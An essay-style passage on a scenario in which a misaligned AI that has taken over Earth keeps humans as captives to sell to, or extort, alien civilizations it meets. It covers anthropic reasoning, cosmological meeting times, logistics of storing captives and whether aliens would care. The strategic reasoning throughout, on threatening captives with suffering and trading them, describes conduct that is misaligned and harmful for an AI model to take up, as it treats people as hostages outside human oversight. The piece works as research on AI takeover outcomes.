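Lukas Finnveden had reached the SIA conclusion earlier by a simpler route, in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019). Let $f$ be the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce an expanding civilization, and $N$ the number of planets from which one could have reached us by now. The chance that none has is about $e^{-Nf}$. SIA multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by roughly $f$, because a universe with more civilizations has more like ours. The result is approximately

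$$\text{weight}(f) \propto p(f)\; f\, e^{-Nf},$$

where $p(f)$ is the prior. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over orders of magnitude, the most favoured value is $f = 1/N$. At that value, we would expect one civilization to have reached us already, and there is a 37% chance that none has. SIA therefore points to a universe where we have been mildly lucky so far and can't expect the luck to last.

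Finnveden then simulated civilizations expanding at 80% of the speed of light, using about 100,000 points to represent 400 billion galaxies. On average, probes from Earth got to only 5% of the reachable universe before anyone else. If Earth had sent none, other civilizations would eventually have claimed 64% of that 5%, and the rest would have stayed empty. The 64% figure stayed between about 50% and 80% under different assumptions about speed, planet formation and how long civilizations take to evolve.

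The result assumes that people in our exact position become more common in step with civilizations in general. A commenter on Finnveden's post compared two theories. In the first, only Earth has life, but it is certain to have it. In the second, every planet has a 50% chance of life. SIA favours the first theory by two to one, because it makes life on Earth twice as likely. So SIA doesn't always favour theories with more aliens. Finnveden defends the assumption by arguing that, before we look, we have no reason to think our own path to civilization is special. If civilizations are ten times more common, we should therefore expect ten times as many like ours. This seems reasonable, since we would need a very good reason to accept a theory that singles out Earth in advance.

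### Probabilities and bets

Finnveden prefers to leave the probabilities alone and ask which universe we should bet on, so he doesn't rely on SIA as a rule about what to believe. Maxime Riché uses Finnveden's and Cook's work in the same way. In a 2025 series that begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché asks how much of humanity's potential share of space other civilizations would take if humanity never expanded. He gets 64% using Finnveden's calculation and 84% using Cook's, a figure he read off a graph.

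Both figures depend on evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what the act causes. The theories give different answers in a very large universe, where exact copies of us may exist in places we can never affect. If my copies reason exactly as I do, my choice is evidence about theirs. An evidential reasoner who cares about the total result therefore gives more weight to crowded universes, because they contain more copies making the same choice. A causal reasoner does not add this weight, and Riché estimates that without it the share falls below 1% on Finnveden's prior and probably below 50% on Cook's.

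So the 84% isn't a probability that aliens exist, and someone can accept the calculation while expecting to find nobody. Riché quotes Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* and thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

Riché's question is also different from whether an expanding AI would meet someone, but part of the answer carries over. Other civilizations can take the space that Earth would have claimed only if they can reach it, and if they can, they would run into an AI that had claimed it first. The chance of a meeting must therefore be at least as high as the average share they would take, provided we weight the universes in the same way. It could be much higher, because one neighbour is enough for a meeting, even if it would have taken only a tiny share.

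The betting argument also applies if the AI reasons evidentially. In the example of the crowded and nearly empty universes, SSA gives a 9% chance that ours is crowded. Suppose keeping captives uses 1 unit of resources and brings a benefit only in the crowded universe. A causal reasoner would keep them only if the benefit were more than 11 units. An evidential reasoner would consider all its copies, 1,000 of them in the crowded universe and one in the other, so it would need a benefit of only about 1.01 units, almost the same as if it were certain of meeting someone.

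This works only if the AI values what its distant copies gain. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible anywhere would count those gains, but one that cares only about paperclips in its own territory would not. Cook similarly compared people who want the greatest total welfare with people who want the highest average. Those who care about the average should mostly bet on being alone, but if trade with neighbours would be profitable enough, even they should bet on having neighbours, because their choices matter most in a universe where they can trade.

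### What the AI could find out

An AI in control of Earth could settle some of this by observation. According to Cook, learning whether red-dwarf planets are habitable is especially valuable for anyone who accepts SSA. The nearest star to the Sun is a red dwarf about 4.2 light-years away, so a probe at half the speed of light would arrive in under nine years. A survey of nearby systems could show whether such planets keep their air and water. If it found life that began independently of life on Earth, the origin of life would no longer look like a hard step. These findings would matter less to an AI that accepts SIA, since it would expect to meet other civilizations whatever the planets were like.

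Watching for the aliens themselves would take far longer. By Cook's estimates, the chance that an expanding civilization comes into view within the next thousand years is negligible even under SIA, and the first sighting is most likely hundreds of millions of years away. The AI would therefore learn almost nothing from a thousand years without a sighting. It could keep watching, because it has no one to bargain with until a neighbour is near, but it would have to decide what to do with living humans long before then.

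## When and where would the meeting happen?

How soon an AI from Earth would meet another expanding civilization depends mainly on how far apart such civilizations start and how fast they spread. Published estimates range from about 200 million to 20 billion years. They differ partly because some give the time until two territories touch, while others give the time until a neighbour becomes visible from Earth. If the AI is also expanding, its territory may touch a neighbour's billions of years before that neighbour is visible from Earth.

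### Distance in an expanding universe

The space between distant galaxies keeps stretching, so a galaxy that is a billion light years away today will be farther away by the time a probe arrives. Astronomers therefore use comoving distance, which is the distance at a given time divided by how much space has stretched compared with today. The comoving distance between two far-apart galaxies hardly changes, so we can treat them as fixed points on a map.

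Everything that crosses this map slows down over time, even light. A beam of light covers one light year of comoving distance per year today, but it will cover only half a light year per year once space has doubled in size. If $a(t)$ is the scale factor, light that leaves now, at $t_0$, has by time $t$ covered

$$\chi(t) = c\int_{t_0}^{t}\frac{dt'}{a(t')}.$$

A civilization that expands at half the speed of light covers half of $\chi$.

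Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, $\chi$ approaches a limit as the light travels for longer. This limit is the event horizon, and a probe or message that leaves Earth today can never reach anything beyond it. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion light years, and Olson gets 16.7 billion from slightly different measurements. Most of the galaxies in very deep photographs of the sky are already beyond it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), and we see them only by light they gave off long ago.

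A single coasting craft would not get as far as these figures suggest, because the expansion of space slows it down. Ord points out that a civilization can avoid most of this loss by making many short trips and getting back up to speed at each stop. The detours need not add much distance, since the routes Olson planned across a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies, with no hop longer than 60 million light years, averaged only about 1% longer than a straight line. This supports his picture of each civilization as a steadily growing sphere.

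### Where two frontiers meet

Olson assumes that the first civilization to reach a galaxy keeps it, and that civilizations don't fight for more. Self-copying probes could fill a galaxy in less time than it takes to fly to the next one, so two civilizations would rarely end up sharing a galaxy. They would stop expanding where they meet, at a thin surface called the domain boundary.

If both start at the same time and expand at the same speed, the boundary is a flat plane halfway between their homes. A head start bends it. Suppose the earlier civilization has already covered a distance $h$ when the later one sets out. The two frontiers reach each point of the boundary at the same moment, so that point must be farther from the earlier civilization's home by exactly $h$:

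$$r_1 - r_2 = h,$$

where $r_1$ is the distance to the earlier civilization's home and $r_2$ the distance to the later one's. On a flat sheet of paper, the points that satisfy this equation form a hyperbola. In three dimensions they form a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the latecomer. If the homes are a distance $D$ apart, the nearest part of the bowl is $(D-h)/2$ from the latecomer's home.

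Two civilizations never meet if $D$ is larger than the sum of the greatest distances they can ever cover. They may still see each other, because light can cross a gap that is too wide for their frontiers to close. The AI could therefore have neighbours with whom it can exchange messages but not territory or captives.

### An example worked through

Suppose two civilizations start today, 3 billion light years apart, and each expands at half the speed of light. They meet halfway, when each has covered 1.5 billion light years. Light travels twice as far in the same time, so the meeting happens when $\chi = 3$ billion light years.

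To turn this into a date, we need to know how space stretches. With Olson's figures for the contents of the universe, the scale factor is very nearly

$$a(t) = 0.774\,\sinh^{2/3}(0.0855\,t),$$

with $t$ in billions of years since the Big Bang. Today is $t_0 = 13.76$, where $a = 1$. Solving

$$\int_{13.76}^{t}\frac{dt'}{a(t')} = 3$$

gives $t \approx 17.1$, so the frontiers meet about 3.35 billion years from now. It would take exactly 3 billion years if space stood still. The journey takes longer because space stretches by about a quarter in the meantime.

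Two civilizations that each expand at half the speed of light close the gap between them as fast as a beam of light would cross it. They therefore never meet if they start farther apart than the distance to the event horizon, which is 16.7 billion light years. Given unlimited time, each could cover half that distance, or about 8.35 billion light years.

The same calculation for other speeds, with the homes still 3 billion light years apart, gives:

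| Speed of each civilization | Frontiers first see each other | Frontiers meet | They never meet if they start farther apart than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 3.0 billion years | 40 billion years | 3.3 billion light years |
| 50% of light speed | 2.15 billion years | 3.35 billion years | 16.7 billion light years |
| 90% of light speed | 1.67 billion years | 1.77 billion years | 30 billion light years |

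A head start makes the meeting happen sooner. If one of the half-speed civilizations had set out a billion years ago, it would already have covered about 0.52 billion light years. The frontiers would then meet about 2.7 billion years from now, 1.24 billion light years from the later civilization's home instead of 1.5 billion.

The frontiers would also meet at different times in different places. In the half-speed example with no head start, they first touch at one point and then, over billions of years, meet farther and farther out along the plane between them. The boundary eventually becomes a disc about 16 billion light years across. Outposts within about 2 billion light years of the first contact would have to deal with the neighbour before they could hear how that contact went. News of it would reach places farther out before either frontier did.

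### How long until the AI meets someone?

Hanson and colleagues expect an Earth-born civilization to meet another between 200 million and 2 billion years from now. The more hard steps they assume, the shorter the wait. In one of their scenarios, with six hard steps and expansion at 50% of the speed of light, a quarter of civilizations meet a neighbour within about 490 million years of starting to expand, and three quarters do within 2.2 billion. With twelve steps and expansion at 75% of the speed of light, those times fall to about 190 million and 880 million years. Some of these civilizations can already see a neighbour when they start expanding. We can't, so an AI from Earth might have to wait longer than they do.

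Cook describes two sample universes in his replication of the grabby aliens model. In the first, about 7,000 expanding civilizations appear in a region the size of the observable universe, and the median time until one becomes visible from Earth is 1.5 billion years. In the second, about 150 appear in the same volume, expanding at 85% of the speed of light, and the median time is 20 billion years.

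Cook's figures are for when light from a neighbour would reach Earth. They need adjusting before we can compare them with Hanson's, because an expanding AI would meet its neighbour somewhere between their homes. Light from the neighbour's home has to cross the whole distance to Earth, but each frontier covers only part of it. If both civilizations start at the same time and expand faster than half the speed of light, their frontiers meet before either civilization could be seen from the other's home.

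In the sparser universe, if a neighbour's light will reach Earth 20 billion years from now and an AI leaves Earth today at the same 85% of light speed, the two frontiers meet after only about 9 billion years. The neighbour's starting date makes almost no difference, because a neighbour that started earlier must also have started farther away for its light to arrive at the same time. In the crowded universe, civilizations already hold 22% of space and their light has reached 35%, which implies that they expand at about 83% of light speed. The frontiers would then meet after roughly a billion years.

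| Model | Typical distance between civilizations' homes | First visible from Earth | Frontiers meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues | 0.4–2.5 billion light years | – | 0.2–2 billion years |
| Cook, about 7,000 civilizations | 4 billion light years | 1.5 billion years | about 1 billion years |
| Cook, about 150 civilizations | 14 billion light years | 20 billion years | about 9 billion years |

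The distances in the table, which are the cube root of the volume available to each civilization, account for most of the disagreement. Cook's crowded universe agrees well with Hanson's model when we compare meetings in both. His sparser universe has about 47 times fewer civilizations, so they are 3.6 times farther apart, and the expansion of space delays their meetings further.

The two universes differ in density because Cook picked them for different purposes. Of his random samples, the crowded one fits our own position best under both SIA and SSA. The sparser one matters most to someone who wants as much total welfare as possible and thinks their influence grows with the territory they end up with, because a civilization from Earth would get 31% of the region it could affect there, compared with about 0.1% in the crowded one. An AI deciding how fast to expand might reason in the same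 way. But when deciding whether to keep captives, it should care more about where it could make a valuable deal, so it has no particular reason to plan for the longer wait in the sparser universe.

None of this applies if the AI is alone, which is likely under SSA with Cook's priors. If it has neighbours, it may well have several. Olson considers a civilization that sees two others starting to expand, both 3 billion light years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky. If all three expand faster than about 76% of the speed of light, the first civilization eventually meets one of the other two whichever direction it expands in. The AI could have more than one chance to use its captives, though these chances might be billions of years apart.

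### Would the AI see its neighbour coming?

Ord points out that a civilization expanding at half the speed of light would be halfway to Earth by the time its first light reached us. From then on, its territory would seem to approach at the speed of light. A civilization expanding at 90% of light speed would have come nine tenths of the way before its first light reached us.

An expanding AI sees the other civilization sooner, because its frontier moves towards the incoming light. In the half-speed example, each frontier sees the other civilization after 2.15 billion years, having travelled 1 billion light years. They meet 1.2 billion years later. At 90% of light speed, the warning time is only about 100 million years, still plenty of time to prepare.

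The neighbour should be easy to notice if it changes how its galaxies look. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson (2015) calculates how large such a territory would appear from Earth today. In the scenarios where we should expect to see any, the nearest typically covers roughly 1% of the sky, a patch over 20 degrees wide, and is about a billion light years away. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, repeats this distance but doesn't test it independently.

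A civilization could also hide by sending out probes and claiming galaxies while putting off any activity that others could see from far away. Ord explains that if each galaxy stays dark until its light can no longer get out of the final territory, nobody outside will notice anything before the frontiers collide. Waiting would waste starlight, but this may not matter much to a patient civilization, because starlight is a small fraction of the energy in a galaxy. Ivliev's quiet civilizations would be equally hard to spot. He points to an infrared survey that found no galaxy giving off the waste heat expected from a civilization using most of its starlight. The survey is evidence against conspicuous neighbours, but it provides little evidence about ones that keep their activity small.

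If alien civilizations hide, the AI gets less warning before it meets them, but the meeting happens at the same time. An AI that expects hidden neighbours would therefore have to decide whether to carry captives to its frontier before it sees any sign of them.

### If dark energy is weakening

These calculations assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. In 2025, researchers on DESI, a survey mapping almost 50 million galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. They put the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is convinced by the result, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is even more confident that the team has misinterpreted it.

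Other analyses differ on how strong the evidence is that dark energy is changing. *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (2025) finds a mild-to-moderate preference for changing dark energy, well short of ruling out the standard model. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) say there is compelling evidence that dark energy is weakening. They also fitted one specific model of dark energy to the data and found a 93.8% preference for a future in which the universe may eventually collapse.

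The dispute hardly matters for a meeting in the next few billion years. Even if space stopped stretching today, the civilizations in the half-speed example would meet after 3 billion years instead of 3.35 billion. It matters much more for distant civilizations, because there is a limit to how far anyone can travel if the expansion keeps accelerating, even if dark energy weakens a little. That limit disappears if the acceleration ends for good and the universe keeps expanding. Ord argues that in a large enough universe, an expanding civilization would then eventually meet others on all sides, however rare they are. The AI would be almost certain to meet someone, but it might have to keep its captives for an extremely long time first.

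### Messages between the two sides

When the half-speed frontiers first see each other, they are 1 billion light years apart. If one sends a question straight away and the other answers at once, the reply arrives about 1.06 billion years later. A second exchange takes only about 120 million years because the frontiers are much closer, and a third takes about 14 million. Both sides could learn a good deal about each other before they meet, including what each has committed to do. After they meet, outposts on either side of the boundary could talk within the time light takes to cross from one galaxy to the next, or faster if they share a galaxy.

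Consulting Earth takes far longer. In the same example, news of the meeting reaches Earth about 5.3 billion years from now, 2 billion years after it happened. Instructions sent back at the speed of light reach the boundary 7.6 billion years from now, about 4.3 billion years after the meeting. That delay is almost as long as the Earth has existed. A question sent today from one home planet to the other would also be answered 7.6 billion years from now.

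Sometimes an answer from Earth could never arrive. Ord calculates that anything leaving Earth today, even at light speed, could go at most 8.2 billion light years away and still return. This limit shrinks over time. In the example at 10% of light speed, the frontiers meet after 40 billion years, only 1.5 billion light years from Earth. A report of the meeting would still reach Earth, but the expansion of space would prevent the reply from ever arriving.

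The system running the frontier would therefore have to bargain without help. It might be a copy of the original AI, or a simpler system with instructions about which offers to accept. Either way, the original AI would have to decide its policy on captives before its probes left, or send changes early enough to arrive in time.

### Where captives would have to be

Earth would be deep inside the AI's territory, so captives who stay there are of little use at the boundary. Suppose that at the half-speed frontier the AI meets a buyer who wants living people from Earth. The request takes 2 billion years to reach Earth, and if the people then travel at half the speed of light, they arrive about 10.2 billion years from now, nearly 7 billion years after the meeting. Threats against captives on Earth have a similar problem, because the other side could not check for billions of years whether the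 AI had carried them out.

Records are much easier to move. The AI could send a copy with its probes and make another at each stop, so that the frontier always had one. Ord's estimate of the number of galaxies implies that about 13 million lie within 1.5 billion light years of Earth, but the AI wouldn't need to store a copy in every one. It could keep copies in a few places near the frontier and transmit them as light when a buyer appears, provided there is a receiver. A copy stored 100 million light years behind the boundary could arrive there a little over 200 million years after it was requested. Transmitting a record from Earth would be much too slow. Even if the AI at the half-speed frontier requested it as soon as it saw the neighbour, the record would arrive about 2 billion years after the meeting.

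Living captives could travel too, but their population would have to survive until the frontier stopped moving. At 25 years per generation, the 3.35 billion years before the half-speed meeting would span more than 130 million generations. Unless the AI controlled their reproduction, the descendants might no longer be human by then. The AI could avoid this by carrying records and making living people from them near the boundary, if it had the technology.

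Even an AI patient enough to wait for a meeting might not be able to simply leave people on Earth, where complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. Some of the meetings that Hanson and colleagues expect would happen within that time, but the half-speed meeting and the one in Cook's sparser universe would come later. For those, the AI would have to keep the planet habitable artificially or house its captives somewhere else.

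In most of these cases, the AI would have to keep captives in some form for at least a couple of hundred million years, and often for billions. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, if dark energy stays constant, groups of galaxies held together by gravity will no longer be able to reach one another, even with a message. After that, the AI could use its captives only to bargain with a civilization in its own group.

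## Would the civilizations it meets care about humans or about suffering?

Human captives give the AI leverage over an alien civilization only if that civilization cares what happens to them. It might care about humans in particular, because it finds them interesting or sees something of itself in them. It might care about any weaker beings that already exist, and want those beings to get some of what they want. Or it might care about suffering, no matter who suffers.

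| What the counterparty cares about | Would it want to buy stored humans? | Would it mind if the AI erased them? | Would it mind if the AI made them suffer? | Could other minds replace humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in particular | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weaker beings that already exist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Suffering anywhere | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A stored brain record feels nothing, so a civilization that cares only about suffering has no reason to buy one and might be relieved if the AI erased it. The AI could still extort such a civilization by threatening to cause suffering, but it wouldn't need humans to do that.

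If a civilization cares about weaker beings that already exist, the AI could sell its human captives to it or extort it by threatening them. But any new minds the AI builds to sell will exist too, and the civilization may want to rescue them as well. Humans keep an advantage only if the civilization thinks people with a history of their own have a stronger claim to rescue than newly made hostages. Concern for humans in particular would have to come from curiosity, taste or a chance resemblance, since no alien species evolved alongside them.

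### How concern for outsiders might evolve

*The Convergent Path to the Stars* (Riché, 2025) lists five ways cooperation can evolve, taken from the biologist Martin Nowak. Animals can help their relatives, return favours, cooperate within a close network, or help others to gain a good reputation. Groups whose members cooperate can also outcompete groups whose members don't. None of this depends on human biology, so it could well happen on other planets.

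But these mechanisms reward helping relatives, useful partners or members of one's own group, or being seen to help. Humans held by a rival AI would not be the aliens' relatives or group members, and could not return a favour. Evolution can therefore explain aliens who keep bargains with their equals more easily than aliens who care about the powerless.

A civilization would care about humans only if something extended its concern to outsiders. Soares (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, suggests that three things extended human concern in this way. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families, they weren't clever enough to work out exactly how much each kindness would benefit them, and they became powerful before natural selection had time to remove the excess concern. He adds that human concern has widened further as people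 have gained power and knowledge. He is unsure how often this combination occurs elsewhere. He tentatively guesses that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly but would kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller share would be friendly.

Wealth might make alien civilizations more generous. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that additional resources bring less and less benefit, so a rich civilization loses little by giving some away or trading them. This is plausible for a species with limited needs, but it fails for an AI that maximizes paperclips, because its millionth galaxy is worth as much to it as its first.

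### How little kindness would be enough?

In another exchange with Soares, Christiano measured kindness by the share of its resources an agent would use to help whatever weak agents exist. He thinks humanity as a whole would use well over a millionth. He was discussing the AI that takes over Earth, and said he had no idea under what conditions evolved life would be kind, but most of his reasoning also applies to aliens. He argued that if a mind has many messy, unrelated preferences, only a tiny part of them has to be kind for it to help. Natural selection hardly acts against using so few resources this way, and humans, the one intelligent species we have observed, do have this preference.

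Even a tiny share of a large territory is a lot. An expanding civilization might have a million galaxies, which is within the range Hanson and colleagues expect. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, a trillionth of that territory is 100,000 stars. The civilization might have to divide these among many weak species, but the Sun alone gives off about two billion times as much energy as Earth receives from it.

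Soares replied that there are many ways to care about weak beings, and that most of them don't involve giving those beings what they want. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the wishes of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help fish grow into creatures that understand friendship. Aliens might likewise prefer to remake humans into something they like better. This is a good reason to doubt that the captives would like what their rescuers did with them. It matters less to the captor, which could sell the humans either way, unless the aliens could make the beings they prefer without buying any humans.

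Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more doubtful that aliens would be kind at all. As Christiano understands him, he attributes human kindness to about ten accidents of our history, such as having to trade favours, using empathy to predict one another, and going through periods of religious belief. Other species would probably not repeat these accidents, so Yudkowsky might give aliens a 5% chance of being nice, and AI systems trained by current methods a chance near zero.

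Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. If ten separate things each made humans somewhat kinder, other species probably have their own causes of kindness. Having many causes should also make species differ less in how kind they are, just as the share of heads varies less across sets of ten coin tosses than across single tosses.

Who is right depends on whether the causes of kindness add up or must all occur together. If kindness needs ten conditions and each has a 75% chance, all ten occur only about 6% of the time, which is close to the figure Christiano attributes to Yudkowsky. If each condition contributes a little on its own, almost every species has some kindness. Human concern seems to come in degrees, from family to strangers to pets to wild animals, which suggests that the causes add up. That makes Christiano's case fairly strong for the trace of kindness he is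 talking about, but it doesn't show that many aliens would be generous.

### What would distant minds value?

Caspar Oesterheld, who studies decision theory, looked for the values that agents in other parts of the universe probably share. He did this in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) because he thinks we may have reason to cooperate even with agents we can never meet. He starts from human values and asks which of them biological and cultural evolution would favour elsewhere. He claims only that this gives "at least weak evidence" about what those agents value.

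Oesterheld draws part of his evidence from psychology. People tend to think about distant things abstractly, focusing on their central features rather than the details. He expects other intelligent species to do the same, because planning ahead and living in large societies both require abstract thought. If so, how much aliens care about distant beings might not depend much on how closely those beings resemble them.

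The captives would be close by when the bargaining starts. Oesterheld points out that most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give rather little to help children far away. Aliens with the same bias might care more about captives at their border than about any number of distant strangers. He also imagines aliens called "Namuhs", who have art, science and philosophy but don't care at all about anyone outside their species. They could be good at cooperating with each other, yet a threat to torture humans wouldn't influence them.

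Humans may agree with one another less than they seem to. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people with very different worldviews all want health, wealth and autonomy partly because these are useful for almost any goal. Aliens would probably find similar things useful, but that tells us little about their ultimate goals, since they might want wealth for something we would find pointless.

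Some aliens may also not feel anything, and such a species might understand pain perfectly well but have no reason to prevent it. Soares puts the odds that many advanced alien species are sentient, meaning that they have experiences, at only 1 to 2 or 1 to 3, though he allows a one-in-four chance that his thinking about this contains a huge mistake. He expects species that evolved consciousness to be far more likely than others to have goals that involve it.

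Humans might also be protected without the civilizations sympathizing with them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that powerful civilizations might share norms, and *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) considers which ones they could agree on. One candidate is a rule against making minds suffer. But the essay counts something as a norm only if several parties expect one another to follow it, and captive humans couldn't enforce one. The rule would protect them only if the strong civilizations had other reasons to adopt it.

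### Should we assume that humanity is typical?

Riché's series *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (2025) includes the hypothesis that a civilization from Earth would create about as much value per unit of resources as other spacefaring civilizations. If that is true and human civilization would spend some resources on helping the weak, we might expect many others to do the same.

*The Convergent Path to the Stars* argues that a series of races narrows down who shapes such a civilization. The kind of life that develops fastest takes most of the space, and is probably based on carbon and water. On each planet, the first species to become intelligent enough prevents later ones from competing. That species is likely to be social and good at learning from others. Societies that can't cooperate may destroy themselves in wars before they leave home. Later races between countries and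 companies leave a fairly small group of people with most of the influence over the first superintelligent AIs.

Riché doesn't claim that aliens will share our moral values, and the post leaves out arguments on the other side. It mainly argues that we know so little about how a species' traits affect the far future that we should assume we are average without strong evidence otherwise. This supports assigning us average expected value, but it's weak support for thinking that aliens' values resemble ours. We should pay the same for two sealed boxes we can't tell apart, even though we have no reason to expect the same contents.

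The philosopher William MacAskill put another problem to Riché in an online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). Suppose human civilization is on course to produce a future of value $V$, but people working together could raise this to $V^+$ or lower it to $V^-$. MacAskill thinks any choice about which of these to assume for aliens is arbitrary, and that we should compare our prospects directly with those of a randomly chosen civilization, which could be better or worse. Riché replied that the problem is small if human efforts change the value by less than 1%, as they might while we remain so unsure of their effects.

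MacAskill's objection is stronger here than in the original discussion, because a misaligned AI has already taken over Earth in this scenario, so one of the futures humans could have avoided has happened. He was sympathetic to the idea that we are roughly typical, and would extend it to civilizations that AIs build. But if Earth is typical even in losing control of its AI, then the AI would typically be dealing with another misaligned AI, which may not share its makers' kindness.

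### Soares's odds for a random alien species

Soares has estimated how well things would go, by human standards, if a random alien species took over the part of the universe we could otherwise reach. He assumes the aliens have solved alignment, meaning that their AI pursues the goals they intended. His odds, converted to percentages, are below, along with his odds for a misaligned AI built by humans.

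| Outcome | Random aliens with aligned AI | Misaligned AI from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of the possible value | 1% | Under 0.5% |
| Somewhat less, but still glorious | 1% | Under 0.5% |
| At least as good as filling space with fairly happy present-day human lives | 43% | Under 0.5% |
| Worse than that but no worse than empty space, with much conscious experience | 22% | 10% |
| The same, with little or no conscious experience | 27% | 90% |
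| Worse than empty space | 5% | Under 0.5% |
| About as bad as physically possible | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% |

He describes these numbers as rough, unstable and off the cuff. They measure how good the aliens' own projects would be, not how likely the aliens would be to trade for captives. A species could fill its galaxies with happy members of its own kind and have no interest in humans. He gives aliens about a 46% chance of producing something at least as good as ordinary happy human lives, but gives misaligned AI almost no chance.

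He also gives an example of how a caring civilization might act. Humans meet ant-like aliens who are about to wipe out a weaker species in their own territory. He thinks the humans should trade for the weaker species' rights instead of going to war. If aliens would do the same for us, the AI could get something from them in exchange for keeping humans alive.

### What if the neighbour is an AI too?

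A civilization that crosses between galaxies very probably has advanced AI, and the system at its frontier is likely to be one. If the aliens aligned it, it may carry on whatever concern they had for outsiders. If they failed, it might still care slightly by accident. Leaving aside whether competition for space removes kind civilizations, the share of counterparties that care is

$$q = a\,k + (1-a)\,m,$$

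where $a$ is the share of expanding civilizations with aligned AI, $k$ is the chance that an aligned one cares in a way the captor can use, and $m$ is the same chance for a misaligned one.

Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If the other two thirds succeed at alignment and both groups are equally likely to expand, $a$ is about 67%. He admits he has little argument for his guess. He thinks alignment is hard but not that hard, and that many species may be cleverer or better coordinated than humans when they attempt it. A hive mind, for instance, would have no rivals to race against.

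The table gives $q$ for that success rate and two lower ones. Christiano attributes the 5% in the first column to Yudkowsky, and the other values of $k$ and $m$ are illustrative.

| Share with aligned AI ($a$) | $k$ = 5%, $m$ = 0 | $k$ = 30%, $m$ = 0 | $k$ = 30%, $m$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 3.3% | 20% | 22% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 3% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 5.3% |

If most species succeed at alignment, the answer depends on whether those species are kind. If hardly any succeed, nearly all the concern comes from misaligned AIs that happen to care a little. Christiano thinks it is quite possible that AI from Earth would accidentally turn out this way, because developers train it to imitate kind people and reward it for appearing kind. Alien developers might do something similar, but they would train their AI to be kind to their own species. Some of that kindness might extend to other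 weak beings, or it might cover only the species that built the AI, like the concern of the Namuhs. So $m$ is probably lower than the chance that a misaligned AI spares its own makers.

$k$ could be low even if alignment succeeds. An aligned AI does what its makers want, and those with the most influence over it may be unrepresentative of their species. Riché expects them to be highly capable and probably interested in power or status. They may not have strong views on suffering. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding quotes the researcher Brian Tomasik, who gives only a 52% chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. If human control makes so little difference, we can't assume that alien control would make much more.

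The aligned share would be higher if misaligned AIs often failed to expand. The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* suggests that superintelligent AI could stop civilizations before they settle other planets. *Civilizational filters and the Fermi paradox* argues more generally that whatever stops some civilizations from expanding also affects which values spread. If only 10% of species align their AI, but nine in ten misaligned AIs break down or stay at home, then about 53% of the civilizations that expand have aligned AI. The captor is some evidence against such a high failure rate, since it's a misaligned AI that did expand.

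Its existence is also evidence that alignment is hard. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with two thirds of species succeeding, or hard, with only 1% succeeding. A misaligned AI takes over in a third of cases if alignment is easy and in 99% if it is hard, so a takeover on Earth makes the hard case about three times as likely as the easy one. With $k$ at 30% and $m$ at zero, the chance that a given neighbour cares falls from 10% to 5%. The update should be smaller if humans were unusually careless, as Soares suspects, because a failure on Earth would then be weaker evidence about other species.

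### Would a small minority be enough?

The AI needs only one neighbour that cares, and it may have many. If civilizations start at random points at the same time and spread equally fast until they fill space, each one ends up bordering about 15 others on average. If the neighbours are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of $n$ neighbours cares is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

At least one neighbour could plausibly care even if only a small minority of civilizations do, but this becomes unlikely if the minority is very small. With 15 neighbours, the chance that at least one cares is 96% if a fifth of civilizations care, 37% if 3% do, and 4% if only 0.3% do.

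The neighbours aren't independent, because alignment is likely to be hard for all of them or for none. In the example where the captor's existence lowers each neighbour's chance of caring to 5%, treating 15 neighbours as independent gives a 56% chance that at least one cares. Accounting for their dependence lowers this to 28%, because adding neighbours hardly helps in the more likely case, where alignment is hard. This considerably weakens the argument that one of many neighbours would care, although 28% is still far from negligible. If even 5% of misaligned AIs happened to care about humans, independently of one another, the chance would be above 50% however hard alignment was.

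The AI might also find buyers beyond its own neighbours. A neighbour with no interest in humans could buy copies of their records to resell. A caring civilization several territories away could then buy the records through a chain of indifferent ones, though each intermediary would want a share of the price.

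## Does competition for space weed out such concern?

The AI can only meet civilizations that have expanded. If concern for others makes a civilization slower to expand, or less inclined to try, the civilizations at the boundary will care less about others than the average advanced species does. The estimates of $q$ so far would then be too high.

Jim Buhler argues for this kind of selection in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), part of his essay series *What values will control the Future?*. He points out that some values lead to more expansion than others. Beings that value spreading for its own sake will probably take more space than beings that hate the thought of polluting it. All else equal, values that favour expansion should therefore be over-represented among the largest civilizations. He considers this trivially true but is unsure how much difference it makes.

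### The disvalue penalty

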